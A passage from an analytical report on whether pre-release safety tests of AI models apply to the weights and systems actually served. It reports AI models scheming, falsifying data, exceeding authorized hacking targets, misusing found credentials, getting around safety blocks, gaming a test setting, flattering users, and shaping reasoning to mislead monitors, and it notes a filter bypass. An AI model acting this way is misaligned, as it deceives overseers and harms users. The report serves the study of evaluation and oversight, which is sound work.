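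Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they too are one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful changes in the card's introductory section. That section of the 5.1 card contains the rule about final snapshots, so the rule probably still applies.

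OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states which version of the model was used test by test. For example, some biology scores come from a helpful-only version, and one outside evaluator had access to a near-final version. OpenAI also warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Scores for the same older model in two system cards may therefore come from different versions.

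xAI tested a near-final checkpoint of Grok 4 Fast. It tested the final checkpoint of Grok 4.20 but gave outside testers an early snapshot. For GPT-5.5 Pro, which spends more computation on each answer than GPT-5.5, OpenAI used GPT-5.5's results as proxies.

| Released model | Version the developer tested | Exceptions and outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | final snapshot, unless stated | several chemical and biological scores from an earlier helpful-only version |
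| Grok 4 Fast | near-final checkpoint | |
| Grok 4.20 | final checkpoint | outside testers had an early snapshot |
| GPT-6 Astra | identified test by test | some scores from a helpful-only version; one outside evaluator had a near-final version |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5, as a proxy | |

"Near-final" is the vaguest term in the table. It suggests that little training remained, but even brief training can change a model's behavior a lot if it targets that behavior. A reader would learn more from a description of the training that followed the tests, along with results from rerunning a few of the tests on the released version.

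A developer can mix up models in its own records. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation that had come from Claude Opus 4.6. The errors were small and Anthropic corrected them openly, but an outsider could hardly have discovered them.

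### Four cases in which the version mattered

OpenAI's system card for o1, a reasoning model it released in December 2024, covered two versions. OpenAI tested a near-final checkpoint for dangerous capabilities, then trained the model further before release. It described the later changes as incremental improvements in following instructions and formats, and judged that the earlier results still applied. That judgment may well have been right, but an agent that often fails a hacking task because it formats its commands badly could do better after this kind of training. Repeating the hardest tests on the released version would have shown whether the earlier results still applied.

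In 2025, Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic had found similar problems, including a tendency to obey harmful system prompts. It continued training, tested both the early snapshot and the final model, and concluded that the behavior had become rare. Apollo's result was a valuable warning, but it was out of date as a description of the released model, and the evidence that the additional training had worked came from Anthropic.

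In both cases the developer disclosed the difference. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick caused more controversy because the tested version made the public one look better than it was. In April 2025 an experimental chat version ranked second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers. The downloadable version placed 32nd when LMArena added it later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, recounts that Meta denied boosting its scores by publishing results from an internal version. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the benchmark results.

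Forlini mainly covers the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI changed several published scores within hours. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, the scaffold and the run. Variation of that size hardly matters for a maths score of 97.6%, but it could exceed the entire hallucination rate.

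A change of checkpoint probably doesn't explain the hallucination figures. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model already on sale, moved at the same time, from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI more likely changed something about the test that affected both models. Whether chance could explain the difference depends on the number of questions. With 500 questions, a drop from 4.2% to 2% would be about twice the typical random variation between runs, and with 5,000 it would be over six times. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, noted that the system card doesn't give the number.

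Another changed score, GPT-5.6 Sol's result on a test of developing cyberattacks, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and that it was looking into restoring the lower figure. Since one model can score twice as high when it reasons more, tests of a proxy that computes less could underestimate what GPT-5.5 Pro can do.

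Comparisons between models can be more reliable than the individual scores. After its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI developed a test in which an agent facing a very hard or impossible hacking task can cheat by attacking a system outside its assignment. OpenAI's launch announcement says Sol exceeded its authorized target 48% of the time, apparently on this test. OpenAI reports 55.4% in the main part of the system card and 59.6% on a slightly updated version of the test. Astra's rate was zero every time. The finding that Astra cheats less than Sol on this test is therefore more reliable than any one figure for Sol.

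### What outside evaluators received

Outside evaluators often have to finish before release, so they are especially likely to receive an earlier version. The Astra card includes results from several of them:

| Evaluator | Subject of the tests | Version as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | deception and sabotage | near-final and "representative" |
| SecureBio | biological risks | pre-release checkpoint, helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards |
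| Gray Swan | malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads | checkpoint with safeguards enabled |
| Irregular | cyberattacks | "Astra" |
| UK AI Security Institute | alignment and monitoring | "Astra" |

SecureBio's access is the most informative for the third premise because it covers several versions. Its biological knowledge scores come from the pre-release checkpoint, some of its agent results come from the helpful-only checkpoint, and its refusal results come from a configuration with safeguards, so a reader can see which version supports each finding.

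The record is less clear for the two best-known independent evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could read Astra's unedited reasoning, which ordinary users can't. It also found that the API left out up to 80% of the summaries of that reasoning on long simulated cyber tasks. It warned that this could weaken monitoring if the omissions continued after release, so it did not assume that customers would get the same service it tested. OpenAI's account doesn't identify the checkpoint used in the institute's tests.

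METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's summary says METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model remains well below the company's human researchers. The summary doesn't identify which snapshot METR tested, and the general description of outside testing mentions only "different iterations", for example with harmlessness training, without it, or both. The card for Mythos 5.2 has sections on tests by both METR and the UK institute, according to Mowshowitz. These published accounts establish that both organizations tested new models in 2026, but not that either had the exact weights that the public received.

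Apollo's main result shows how hard it is to check that a snapshot is representative. In a simulated research task, the near-final Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the developer repeated the 10,000 runs on the released version, the count would have to reach about 31 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, so the rerun could miss a 50% increase in the rate of falsification. By contrast, a few dozen runs would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between Sol and Astra.

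Apollo had other reasons to be cautious. It had only three days for testing, and in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning level, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. That conclusion would have held even if the tested and released weights had been identical.

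### Reasons to test early, and their limits

Testing an early snapshot gives evaluators more time. If they received only the finished model, the developer would have to delay the release or give them just a few days. An early snapshot lets them find problems while the developer can still fix them through training, as with Opus 4, although training away one failure can create another.

Developers can partly guard against this by repeating old tests after fixing a model. OpenAI reran known jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, against Astra and found no material regressions. It also searched for new jailbreaks, found some that helped with developing cyberattacks, and added mitigations, which it continues to test against new attacks.

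Testing a series of snapshots can also show when a behavior appeared, which testing only the final version cannot. OpenAI measured how well its models follow user instructions about what to write in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. This ability is worrying because a model could use it to mislead a monitor that reads the reasoning. In answers with 750 to 1,250 tokens of reasoning, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Snapshots showed that Astra's ability grew especially during reinforcement learning, which was not the case for earlier models.

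Testing early snapshots can also reveal flaws in the test itself. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told that each set of five contained exactly one. Some interim checkpoints inferred this from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test, partly for this reason.

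Trends across earlier versions are weaker evidence about later ones. The last phase of training may teach something different, so a steady trend through versions 700, 800 and 900 may not continue to version 940. A trend can also improve because the problem has become harder to detect. OpenAI tracked how often Astra's reasoning showed it adapting its behavior to a grader or monitor, and noted that such reasoning may not remain legible as training continues. A falling rate could then mean either that the model adapts its behavior less often or that its written reasoning no longer shows it.

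The third reason is that developers need helpful-only versions, which don't refuse, to measure what a model can do. A developer who wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon learns little from a refusal, because a user may find a jailbreak. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about practical problems in creating biological threats. Astra answered 63.33% correctly, well below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and partial answer as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the experts. The two scores are a lower and an upper estimate of what the model knows, and testing a helpful-only version can narrow the range.

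OpenAI's results for three harder biology tests show that the helpful-only score is not a strict ceiling on what the released model can do.

| Test | Astra | Helpful-only version | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

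On the first test, the helpful-only version did worse than Astra. Random variation or the two versions' different training could explain the difference. OpenAI sensibly reports whichever result is closer to the level of concern. All the scores are far enough from that level that the choice of version makes no difference here.

Testing a different snapshot could matter in a close case, particularly if the helpful-only version is older. Suppose an early helpful-only version scores 0.57 against a threshold of 0.60, and the developer then trains the main model for another month on scientific tasks. The main model might now exceed the threshold once someone gets past its refusals. To find out, the developer would need to make a new helpful-only version from the later weights, or train the final model not to refuse and test that.

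A high score on a helpful-only version gives more reason for concern than a low score gives for reassurance. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for its second tier of concern about manipulation campaigns. It called the result inconclusive because the model came close to the maximum score and the targets were simulated people. Only tests of a version with harmlessness training can show whether the released model would refuse to run such a campaign.

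### Testing snapshots until one passes

Testing the final snapshot ensures that the tested and released weights are the same, but the developer may have used the same tests to choose that snapshot. A critic of Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 raised this objection. If a developer repeats the same tests on new snapshots until one passes, then releases it, the released model will have passed whether or not it is safe.

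Suppose a model fails on 1% of the requests that users send, and the developer tests it on 200 of them, chosen at random. The chance of seeing no failures is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13.

The test would therefore catch this model 87% of the time. Now suppose the developer has 20 snapshots, each with the same true failure rate of 1%. The chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − (1 − 0.13)^20 ≈ 0.94.

The developer can almost always find a snapshot with a clean record, although none of them is any better than the others.

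Before testing, a developer might consider it equally likely that every snapshot fails on 1% of requests or that every snapshot fails on only 0.01%. A single snapshot would pass 13% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second, so a pass lowers the probability of the 1% failure rate from 50% to about 12%. If the developer reports only that at least one of 20 snapshots passed, the evidence is much weaker. The probability falls only to about 49%, because at least one snapshot would probably pass in either case.

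The calculation assumes that the snapshots pass or fail independently, but snapshots from one training run are closely related and may fail on the same requests. If all 20 gave identical answers to the same 200 prompts, the chance that at least one passes would still be 13%. The real figure for a fixed test would usually be between 13% and 94%.

Training on the failures can be worse than the independent case. A model with a 1% failure rate will fail on about two of the 200 prompts. If the developer trains the model on those two until it handles them correctly, it will pass the test every time. Its failure rate on other requests may have dropped too, if the training generalized, or may still be close to 1%, and the developer can no longer use the test to find out which.

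Selecting snapshots by their test results is still useful when their failure rates differ. If half the snapshots fail on 1% of requests and half on 0.1%, a snapshot that passes is from the better half about 86% of the time. The problem is using the same result both to choose a snapshot and to certify it.

The developer can correct this by choosing the snapshot first and then testing it on 200 prompts that played no part in the choice or in training. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of a pass is again 13%, however many snapshots were tested earlier. Finding no failures on 200 prompts gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate, so ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300 prompts with no failures.

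A longer test can also work if the developer has only selected among snapshots and never trained on the prompts. If 20 independent snapshots each have a 1% failure rate, the chance that at least one passes a test of about 600 prompts is 5%. Making the test longer doesn't help if the developer trains on every failure, because the model can learn the correct answers to the longer test too.

If a model fails a fresh test, the developer will probably train it again. The test's prompts will then have influenced the model, so the next version will need a new set. The critic therefore suggested that developers consult some tests much less often during training, and ideally only once, at the end.

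Members of the Opus 4 card team replied that the criticism didn't describe their process well. They had not trained hard against a fixed set of alignment tests, and much of their work relied on people and programs that adapted their attacks to the model. When they had used one evaluation heavily in training, they gave more weight to others. They also argued that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up in some earlier snapshot. But they acknowledged that they had not held back any evaluation entirely until the end, and one of them accepted that repeatedly training a model until the best attackers find nothing raises many of the same concerns.

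OpenAI came closer to a fresh test with Astra, as it says it built two of its alignment tests after training had finished. In one, a second AI model has just blocked an action as unsafe, and the test measures whether the agent tries to get around the block. Sol did so in 5% of runs at the highest reasoning level and Astra in none. In the other, the obstacle is a warning or an access restriction in the agent's working environment. Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

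These results can't come from training on the test prompts, which didn't exist during training. The 19% is also reassuring about the test, because a developer who wanted a clean record would not have stopped there. The main remaining doubt is how much the new situations differed from those in training. If the same team writes the training tasks and the new test, both may leave out the same kinds of situation. OpenAI addressed this in its jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that had not produced any training data.

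### Replaying conversations that an older model began

Developers can also create realistic tests by replaying past conversations. They take conversations from a model already in use, cut each one off before the last response, and have the new model write that response. The prompts come from real work, and developers can run the test before anyone uses the new model.

OpenAI did this with 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. In each task, the agent had used at least one tool, and OpenAI could reconstruct both the conversation and the files. Astra and Sol each wrote a new final turn, with everything before it unchanged. They ran in the same software as in normal use, with its system prompt. A final turn can include many actions, such as running a program or editing a file. Since the original tools were no longer available, another language model simulated their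 responses and could run code in the reconstructed workspace to do so.

A monitor then graded each turn for misaligned behavior on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. In one such case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications, found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

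| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 3 or higher | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning that showed awareness of a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Because both models continued the same conversations, differences in task difficulty can't explain the result. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the 95% range for the reduction at level 3 or higher is about 30% to 69% if the flags are independent. A later replay of 50,319 tasks gave nearly the same rate for Sol, 0.131%, which suggests the measurement is repeatable.

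The simulation was realistic but imperfect. OpenAI showed Sol pairs of endings, one original and one simulated by Astra, and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated ending 42.6% of the time, when 50% would be expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's greater awareness of tests might also have improved its behavior. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at level 3. This weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the models may have had suspicions they didn't write down.

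A more serious concern is that the monitor judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning. In separate tests, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was usually shorter than Sol's and less likely to reveal misbehavior. If the monitor's detection rate for serious violations was less than half as high for Astra as for Sol, that alone could account for the difference. OpenAI doesn't report how often the monitor missed violations in the replay, so we can be more confident that flags fell by 53% than that violations did.

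Replays also start from situations that the older models created, but a new model's results depend on the situations it reaches itself, as the performance difference lemma shows. Suppose that in 5% of tasks the new model begins by giving itself broad permissions, which the older model never did, and that a tenth of those tasks end in a serious violation. Serious violations would then occur in 0.5% of all tasks, about eight times the rate in Astra's replay. A replay that starts after the older model's careful opening would miss all of these violations. The replayed tasks also came from OpenAI's employees, and the company cautions that outside customers may use the model differently.

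To find problems of this kind, a developer has to run the new model on some tasks from the beginning. This is more expensive, and it is harder to simulate because the user's later messages were replies to the older model and may no longer make sense. The developer could start with tasks that need only one instruction, then cover longer conversations in a trial with a small group of employees.

Replays are better suited to comparing two nearby versions, such as 900 and 940. Both can continue the same conversations, and the fact that an older model began them gives neither an obvious advantage. The developer can also read the cases where the two versions act differently, which may reveal a change long before the total flag counts do. When violations are rare, the totals reliably show only large changes, even at this scale. If version 900 had 34 serious flags, version 940 would need about 53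 before the increase was clearly more than chance.

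## How the served system departs from the released model

Even a perfect test of version 940 covers only the weights and setup that the testers had. Customers use a system that the developer or a hosting company has built around those weights and can alter at any time. The fourth premise of the safety argument is that the released model represents this served system. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update if it materially affects what users experience and the provider doesn't publicly disclose it. An undisclosed new filter can therefore be a silent update even if the weights stay the same. Their three layers (model, system and surface) are useful because changes to different layers can undermine different test results.

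### Rounding the weights to save memory

At the model layer, a provider can train the released weights further, replace the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it (distillation), or store the weights in fewer bits (quantization). A common 4-bit method divides the weights into groups of 64, spaces sixteen values evenly from the smallest weight in each group to the largest, and rounds each weight to the nearest value. If a group runs from −0.30 to 0.30, the values are 0.04 apart, so a weight of 0.013 becomes 0.02 and no weight moves by more than 0.02. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and the largest error is about a seventeenth as large. This rounding changes the weights themselves, unlike the engine rounding described earlier.

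A 4-bit copy of a model takes up about a quarter of the space of the 16-bit original and is nearly as capable. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested whether such copies still refuse the same requests, using three open-weight chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request and let the model continue. The other gave the models 400 jailbreak prompts and let them answer from the beginning. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of answers that complied.

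| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer already started | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Model starts its own answer | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the changes of +6.2 and −10.3 points were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and they went in opposite directions. The Qwen2.5 copy continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Those figures come from an AI judge, which missed many answers that reached the length limit just as they began to comply. By Kaya's own blind labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. The Llama copy complied with 34.8% of the jailbreaks, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its lower compliance may not mean it was safer.

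For the two models that had changed, Kaya then built copies with the rounding errors shuffled or replaced by random noise, to check whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Individual copies shifted by several points in either direction, but the average shift was only +0.4 points for Qwen2.5 and −1.1 for Llama. The engineer in the password example would have predicted these small averages, since errors unrelated to safety should roughly cancel out. But a customer gets a single 4-bit copy, and the effect of its particular set of errors can be large. When Kaya scaled the real errors up or down, the change in behavior grew or shrank almost in proportion.

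Ordinary quality checks can miss the problem. With half the real errors, the Llama copy was already 5.8 points less compliant, while its average log-probability on harmless text had changed by only 0.005 nats per token. The number of bits doesn't reliably predict the problem either. Q4_K_M, a popular format from the program llama.cpp, uses five bits per weight on average and shifted neither model. Another format with the same average raised Qwen2.5's likelihood of continuing a harmful answer by 4.1 points.

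Earlier audits disagreed, as one would expect if every quantized copy has its own effect. According to Kaya, Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantized variants and found no method consistently safest. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), some formats changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, but no Q4_K_M copy changed them by more than 3. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Meditron-7B's refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell from 10.2% to 7.3% at 4 bits. The differences between models were much larger, with refusal rates ranging from 10.2% to 74.9% before quantization. The study also found that a model can keep nearly all its accuracy on medical exam questions without keeping its refusals.

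Quantization can also be an attack, because someone can prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly once a user quantizes them.

Most of this evidence comes from small open-weight models, which anyone can quantize and test. It doesn't show that the large models behind commercial chatbots shift by similar amounts. For a developer who wants to save memory, 8 bits looks much safer than 4. The compliance rate didn't change significantly for any of Kaya's 8-bit copies, although the judge's verdict changed for 3% to 10% of individual prompts. A developer who serves version 940 in 4 bits should repeat the safety tests on the 4-bit copy.

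### Names that move to new models

Providers also replace a model's weights while keeping its name. A customer's program requests a model by name, and the provider's server runs the snapshot that name currently refers to. A name that the provider can point to a different snapshot is called an alias. When the provider repoints an alias, the customer's program keeps working without code changes, but a different model produces the answers.

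DeepSeek has offered an alias called deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months, about one every two months. In one of these changes, DeepSeek moved both deepseek-chat and its coding alias, deepseek-coder, to DeepSeek V2.5, but kept the old names so that customers' programs would not break. A hospital that tested deepseek-chat before connecting it to a booking system would soon have been relying on a model it had never tested. It could have learned this from DeepSeek's release notes, but only if someone there was reading them.

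Google and Anthropic also offer aliases that move from one snapshot to another, and fixed names that always refer to the same snapshot. Choosing a fixed name protects a customer from a change of snapshot, but the system prompt, filters and routing can still change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users couldn't choose a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o, and by May 2025 the model under that name had received five major updates since its launch (Willison, 2025). On April 25 that year, OpenAI released an update that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

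According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline evaluations didn't catch the update's sycophancy, and the people who tried the model before release had instructions to focus on tone and style, not on sycophancy. Some of them felt the model was slightly "off". But OpenAI had also run A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. Users had rated the new version well, and OpenAI released it. Public complaints then revealed the problem, and OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

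The testers had examined the right version, but their tests didn't measure sycophancy, so better version control would not have prevented this failure. The A/B tests may even have rewarded sycophancy, since people tend to like flattery. Version control matters more for anyone outside OpenAI who was relying on older results, because the safety tests from GPT-4o's launch were run on a model several updates earlier with the same name. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists planned repairs to both the training and the system prompt, so a fault in the weights led to a change at the system layer too.

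### One set of weights behind different filters

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show how much the system layer can change by itself. Anthropic launched them on June 9, 2026 with identical weights. Mythos went to a small group of vetted partners. Fable went to the public, with extra filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation and the development of frontier AI models. Anthropic describes what happens to a request about hacking:

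1. A small classifier reads the model's activations. It screens all traffic.
2. If it finds the exchange suspicious, it passes it to a separate language model, which decides, in combination with the first verdict, whether to block it.
3. In Anthropic's apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Through the API, the request fails with a stated reason unless the customer has turned on the same fallback.

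Anthropic set the filters cautiously, knowing they would catch some harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the other sessions, users were in effect talking to Mythos.

The filters also change what a safety claim about Fable means. They triggered so consistently in Anthropic's hacking tests that the company concluded Fable offered no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 and published hacking scores only for Mythos. The claim about Fable therefore depends on claims about the filters and another model. In a test of attacks on a browser component, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Fable's own weights could therefore be used for a good deal of work before the filters triggered.

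A developer can change these rules without changing the weights, and the rules are likely to differ in the next release. For example, Anthropic set Fable 5.1's filters to allow some searching for software vulnerabilities.

System prompts can matter as much as filters. Anthropic ran long simulated conversations with several models, both through the API without a system prompt and with the system prompt of its chatbot, claude.ai. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model responded appropriately throughout.

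| Model and subject | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, suicide and self-harm | 58% | 96% |
| Opus 4.8, suicide and self-harm | 61% | 85% |
| Sonnet 4.6, suicide and self-harm | 74% | 82% |
| Fable 5, child safety | 88% | 96% |
| Sonnet 4.6, child safety | 92% | 85% |

On suicide and self-harm, Fable had the lowest score of the three models through the API (58%) and the highest on claude.ai (96%). The margins of error are wide, up to 14 points for Fable, but the difference is too large to be chance. Anthropic had found that the model suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker, and had rewritten the claude.ai system prompt to discourage this. A company that builds its own counseling app through the API gets the same weights without that prompt. Anthropic advises such developers to add similar safeguards. The 96% doesn't apply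 to a product without them, and developers would have to test their own prompt to find out how their product scores.

### Scoring the model or the system

Because of Fable's fallback, independent evaluators had to decide what they were measuring. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes their choices.

 

Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, counted answers from Opus 4.8 as Fable's. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks, and Fable ranked first. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with Opus 4.8 filling in and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable's score on the overall Vals AI index, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to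 94th. If both scores come from the same answers, Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct ones.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks that Fable completed alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took part. The pass rate was 22.8% for the first group and 22.0% for all tasks. The evaluators had to search a separate event log to tell the two groups apart, because the answers didn't show which model had written them. A fourth organization, the ARC Prize Foundation, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions.

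Both ways of scoring are valid, but they serve different purposes. To learn what an attacker could do after getting past the filters, evaluators need to test the weights alone. Scores with fallback are better for a customer deciding what to buy, but *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out that they can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts the filters. An evaluator can make either score more useful by reporting the date of the test and the share of answers that came from another model.

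### A different model partway through a task

The fallback can also happen in the middle of a session, which is a change at the surface layer. On Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable's attempts triggered a filter, and Opus 4.8 then did the rest of the task. Mythos scored 88.0%, Fable 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. If the filtered attempts had succeeded at Opus 4.8's overall rate and the rest at Mythos's, Fable would have scored about 86.9%. Its actual score may be lower by chance, because the flagged tasks were unusually hard, or because Opus 4.8 does worse when it takes over another model's half-finished work.

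A handover raises the same safety problem as a training answer written by several versions. Opus 4.8 inherits a plan, open files and permissions that another model chose, so tests that start Opus 4.8 at the beginning of a task are weak evidence of how it behaves after a handover. Anthropic ran about 440 simulated conversations designed to elicit misuse with Fable's filters and fallback switched on. More than half involved a handover, and Fable appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 alone. Anthropic's main alignment audit was about six times as large and used the weights without these safeguards.

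Companies that host the same model can also serve it differently, so a customer who changes suppliers may get different behavior under the same model name. Abraham and Bucknall found that, by default, Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Together AI and Groq both host the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI states the number format it uses. A host may also keep offering a model after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10, 143 days later.

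### Faults that nobody intended

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers overlapped. InfoQ (2025) summarizes the company's account:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. They had been set up for much longer inputs.
- A configuration mistake on one type of chip caused errors as the model generated tokens. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
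- A compiler bug interfered with the step that picks out the most likely next tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The routing error began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a server that had handled a request was likely to get the follow-up messages too. Some users could therefore have problems throughout a session while others noticed none.

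Tests before release could not have covered these faults, which arose in the servers after the models were on sale. Users' complaints revealed them. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause, and Anthropic didn't deploy its fix for the routing error until September 4, a month after the error began. A fixed snapshot name would not have helped customers either, since the servers were running the weights it named.

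In June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately reduced the model's abilities when someone used it to develop frontier AI models. The safeguard did not switch to Opus 4.8 or notify the user. Anthropic disclosed it, estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and replaced it within two days with the visible fallback that the other filters use. Anthropic had tested the safeguard before launch, and early prototypes had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. But an outside evaluator whose questions triggered the launch version would have recorded weak answers from Fable 5, with no sign in the response that anything had altered the model.

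### When the served system is safer than the weights

Developers can reply that most of these layers exist to make the product safer, so testing the bare weights overstates the danger, and there is good evidence for this. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their own default filters. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) goes further and argues that the deployed system is the right thing to assess. It considers a router a safety policy because the router determines which requests get a stronger model, fresh evidence or a human check.

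For filters, the reply can be made precise:

harm rate of the system = share of requests that pass the filter and get a harmful answer + share that the filter diverts and the fallback model answers harmfully.

If the filter only blocks, the second term is zero, and the system can't give more harmful answers than the weights alone would. With a fallback, the system is safer than the weights alone as long as the second model does less harm than the first on the diverted requests. Suppose the weights alone would answer 20 of 1,000 requests harmfully. If the filter diverts 15 of those 20 and the fallback model answers 3 of them harmfully, the system gives 8 harmful answers instead of 20. This is why Anthropic can treat its results for Mythos as the more conservative view of Fable. However, this argument covers only harmful answers, not the harm of refusing someone who needs help or of stopping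 an agent halfway through moving a company's files.

Changes to the weights or the system prompt have no such guarantee, because they can alter every answer. Sonnet 4.6's child safety score was 92% through the API and 85% with the claude.ai prompt, a drop larger than the margins of error. Fable refused 0.01% of harmless but sensitive requests through the API and 0.49% on claude.ai. That increase is a minor drawback compared with the improvement on self-harm, but nobody could have known either figure without testing the prompt.

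The guarantee for filters also holds only while the filters work. The UK AI Security Institute found a way past Fable's hacking filters for single questions within a few hours, and extended it to some multi-step tasks in about two more days. Filters can also fail without an attacker. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system short of computing capacity may respond by cutting the model's context, retrieving fewer documents or switching off a verifier. A developer that relies on such safeguards should therefore run some of the safety tests through the public product, on each surface it sells, at both busy and quiet hours.

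## Monitors and reward models fitted to an earlier version

The fifth premise of the safety argument is that monitors and reward models fitted to one version still work on the next. This premise matters for any filter that reads a model's activations, such as the first filter around Claude Fable 5, because an update changes those activations.

### What an activation monitor reads

The most common activation monitor is a linear probe. To build one that recognizes harmful requests, a developer collects several hundred prompts, labels each as harmful or harmless, and runs them through the model. At any given layer, the model represents a prompt as a list of several thousand numbers, h. The developer fits a weight for each of these numbers, so that

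score = w · h + b

is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The expression w · h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results, and b is a constant. The probe raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold. This takes far less computation than having a second model read the prompt.

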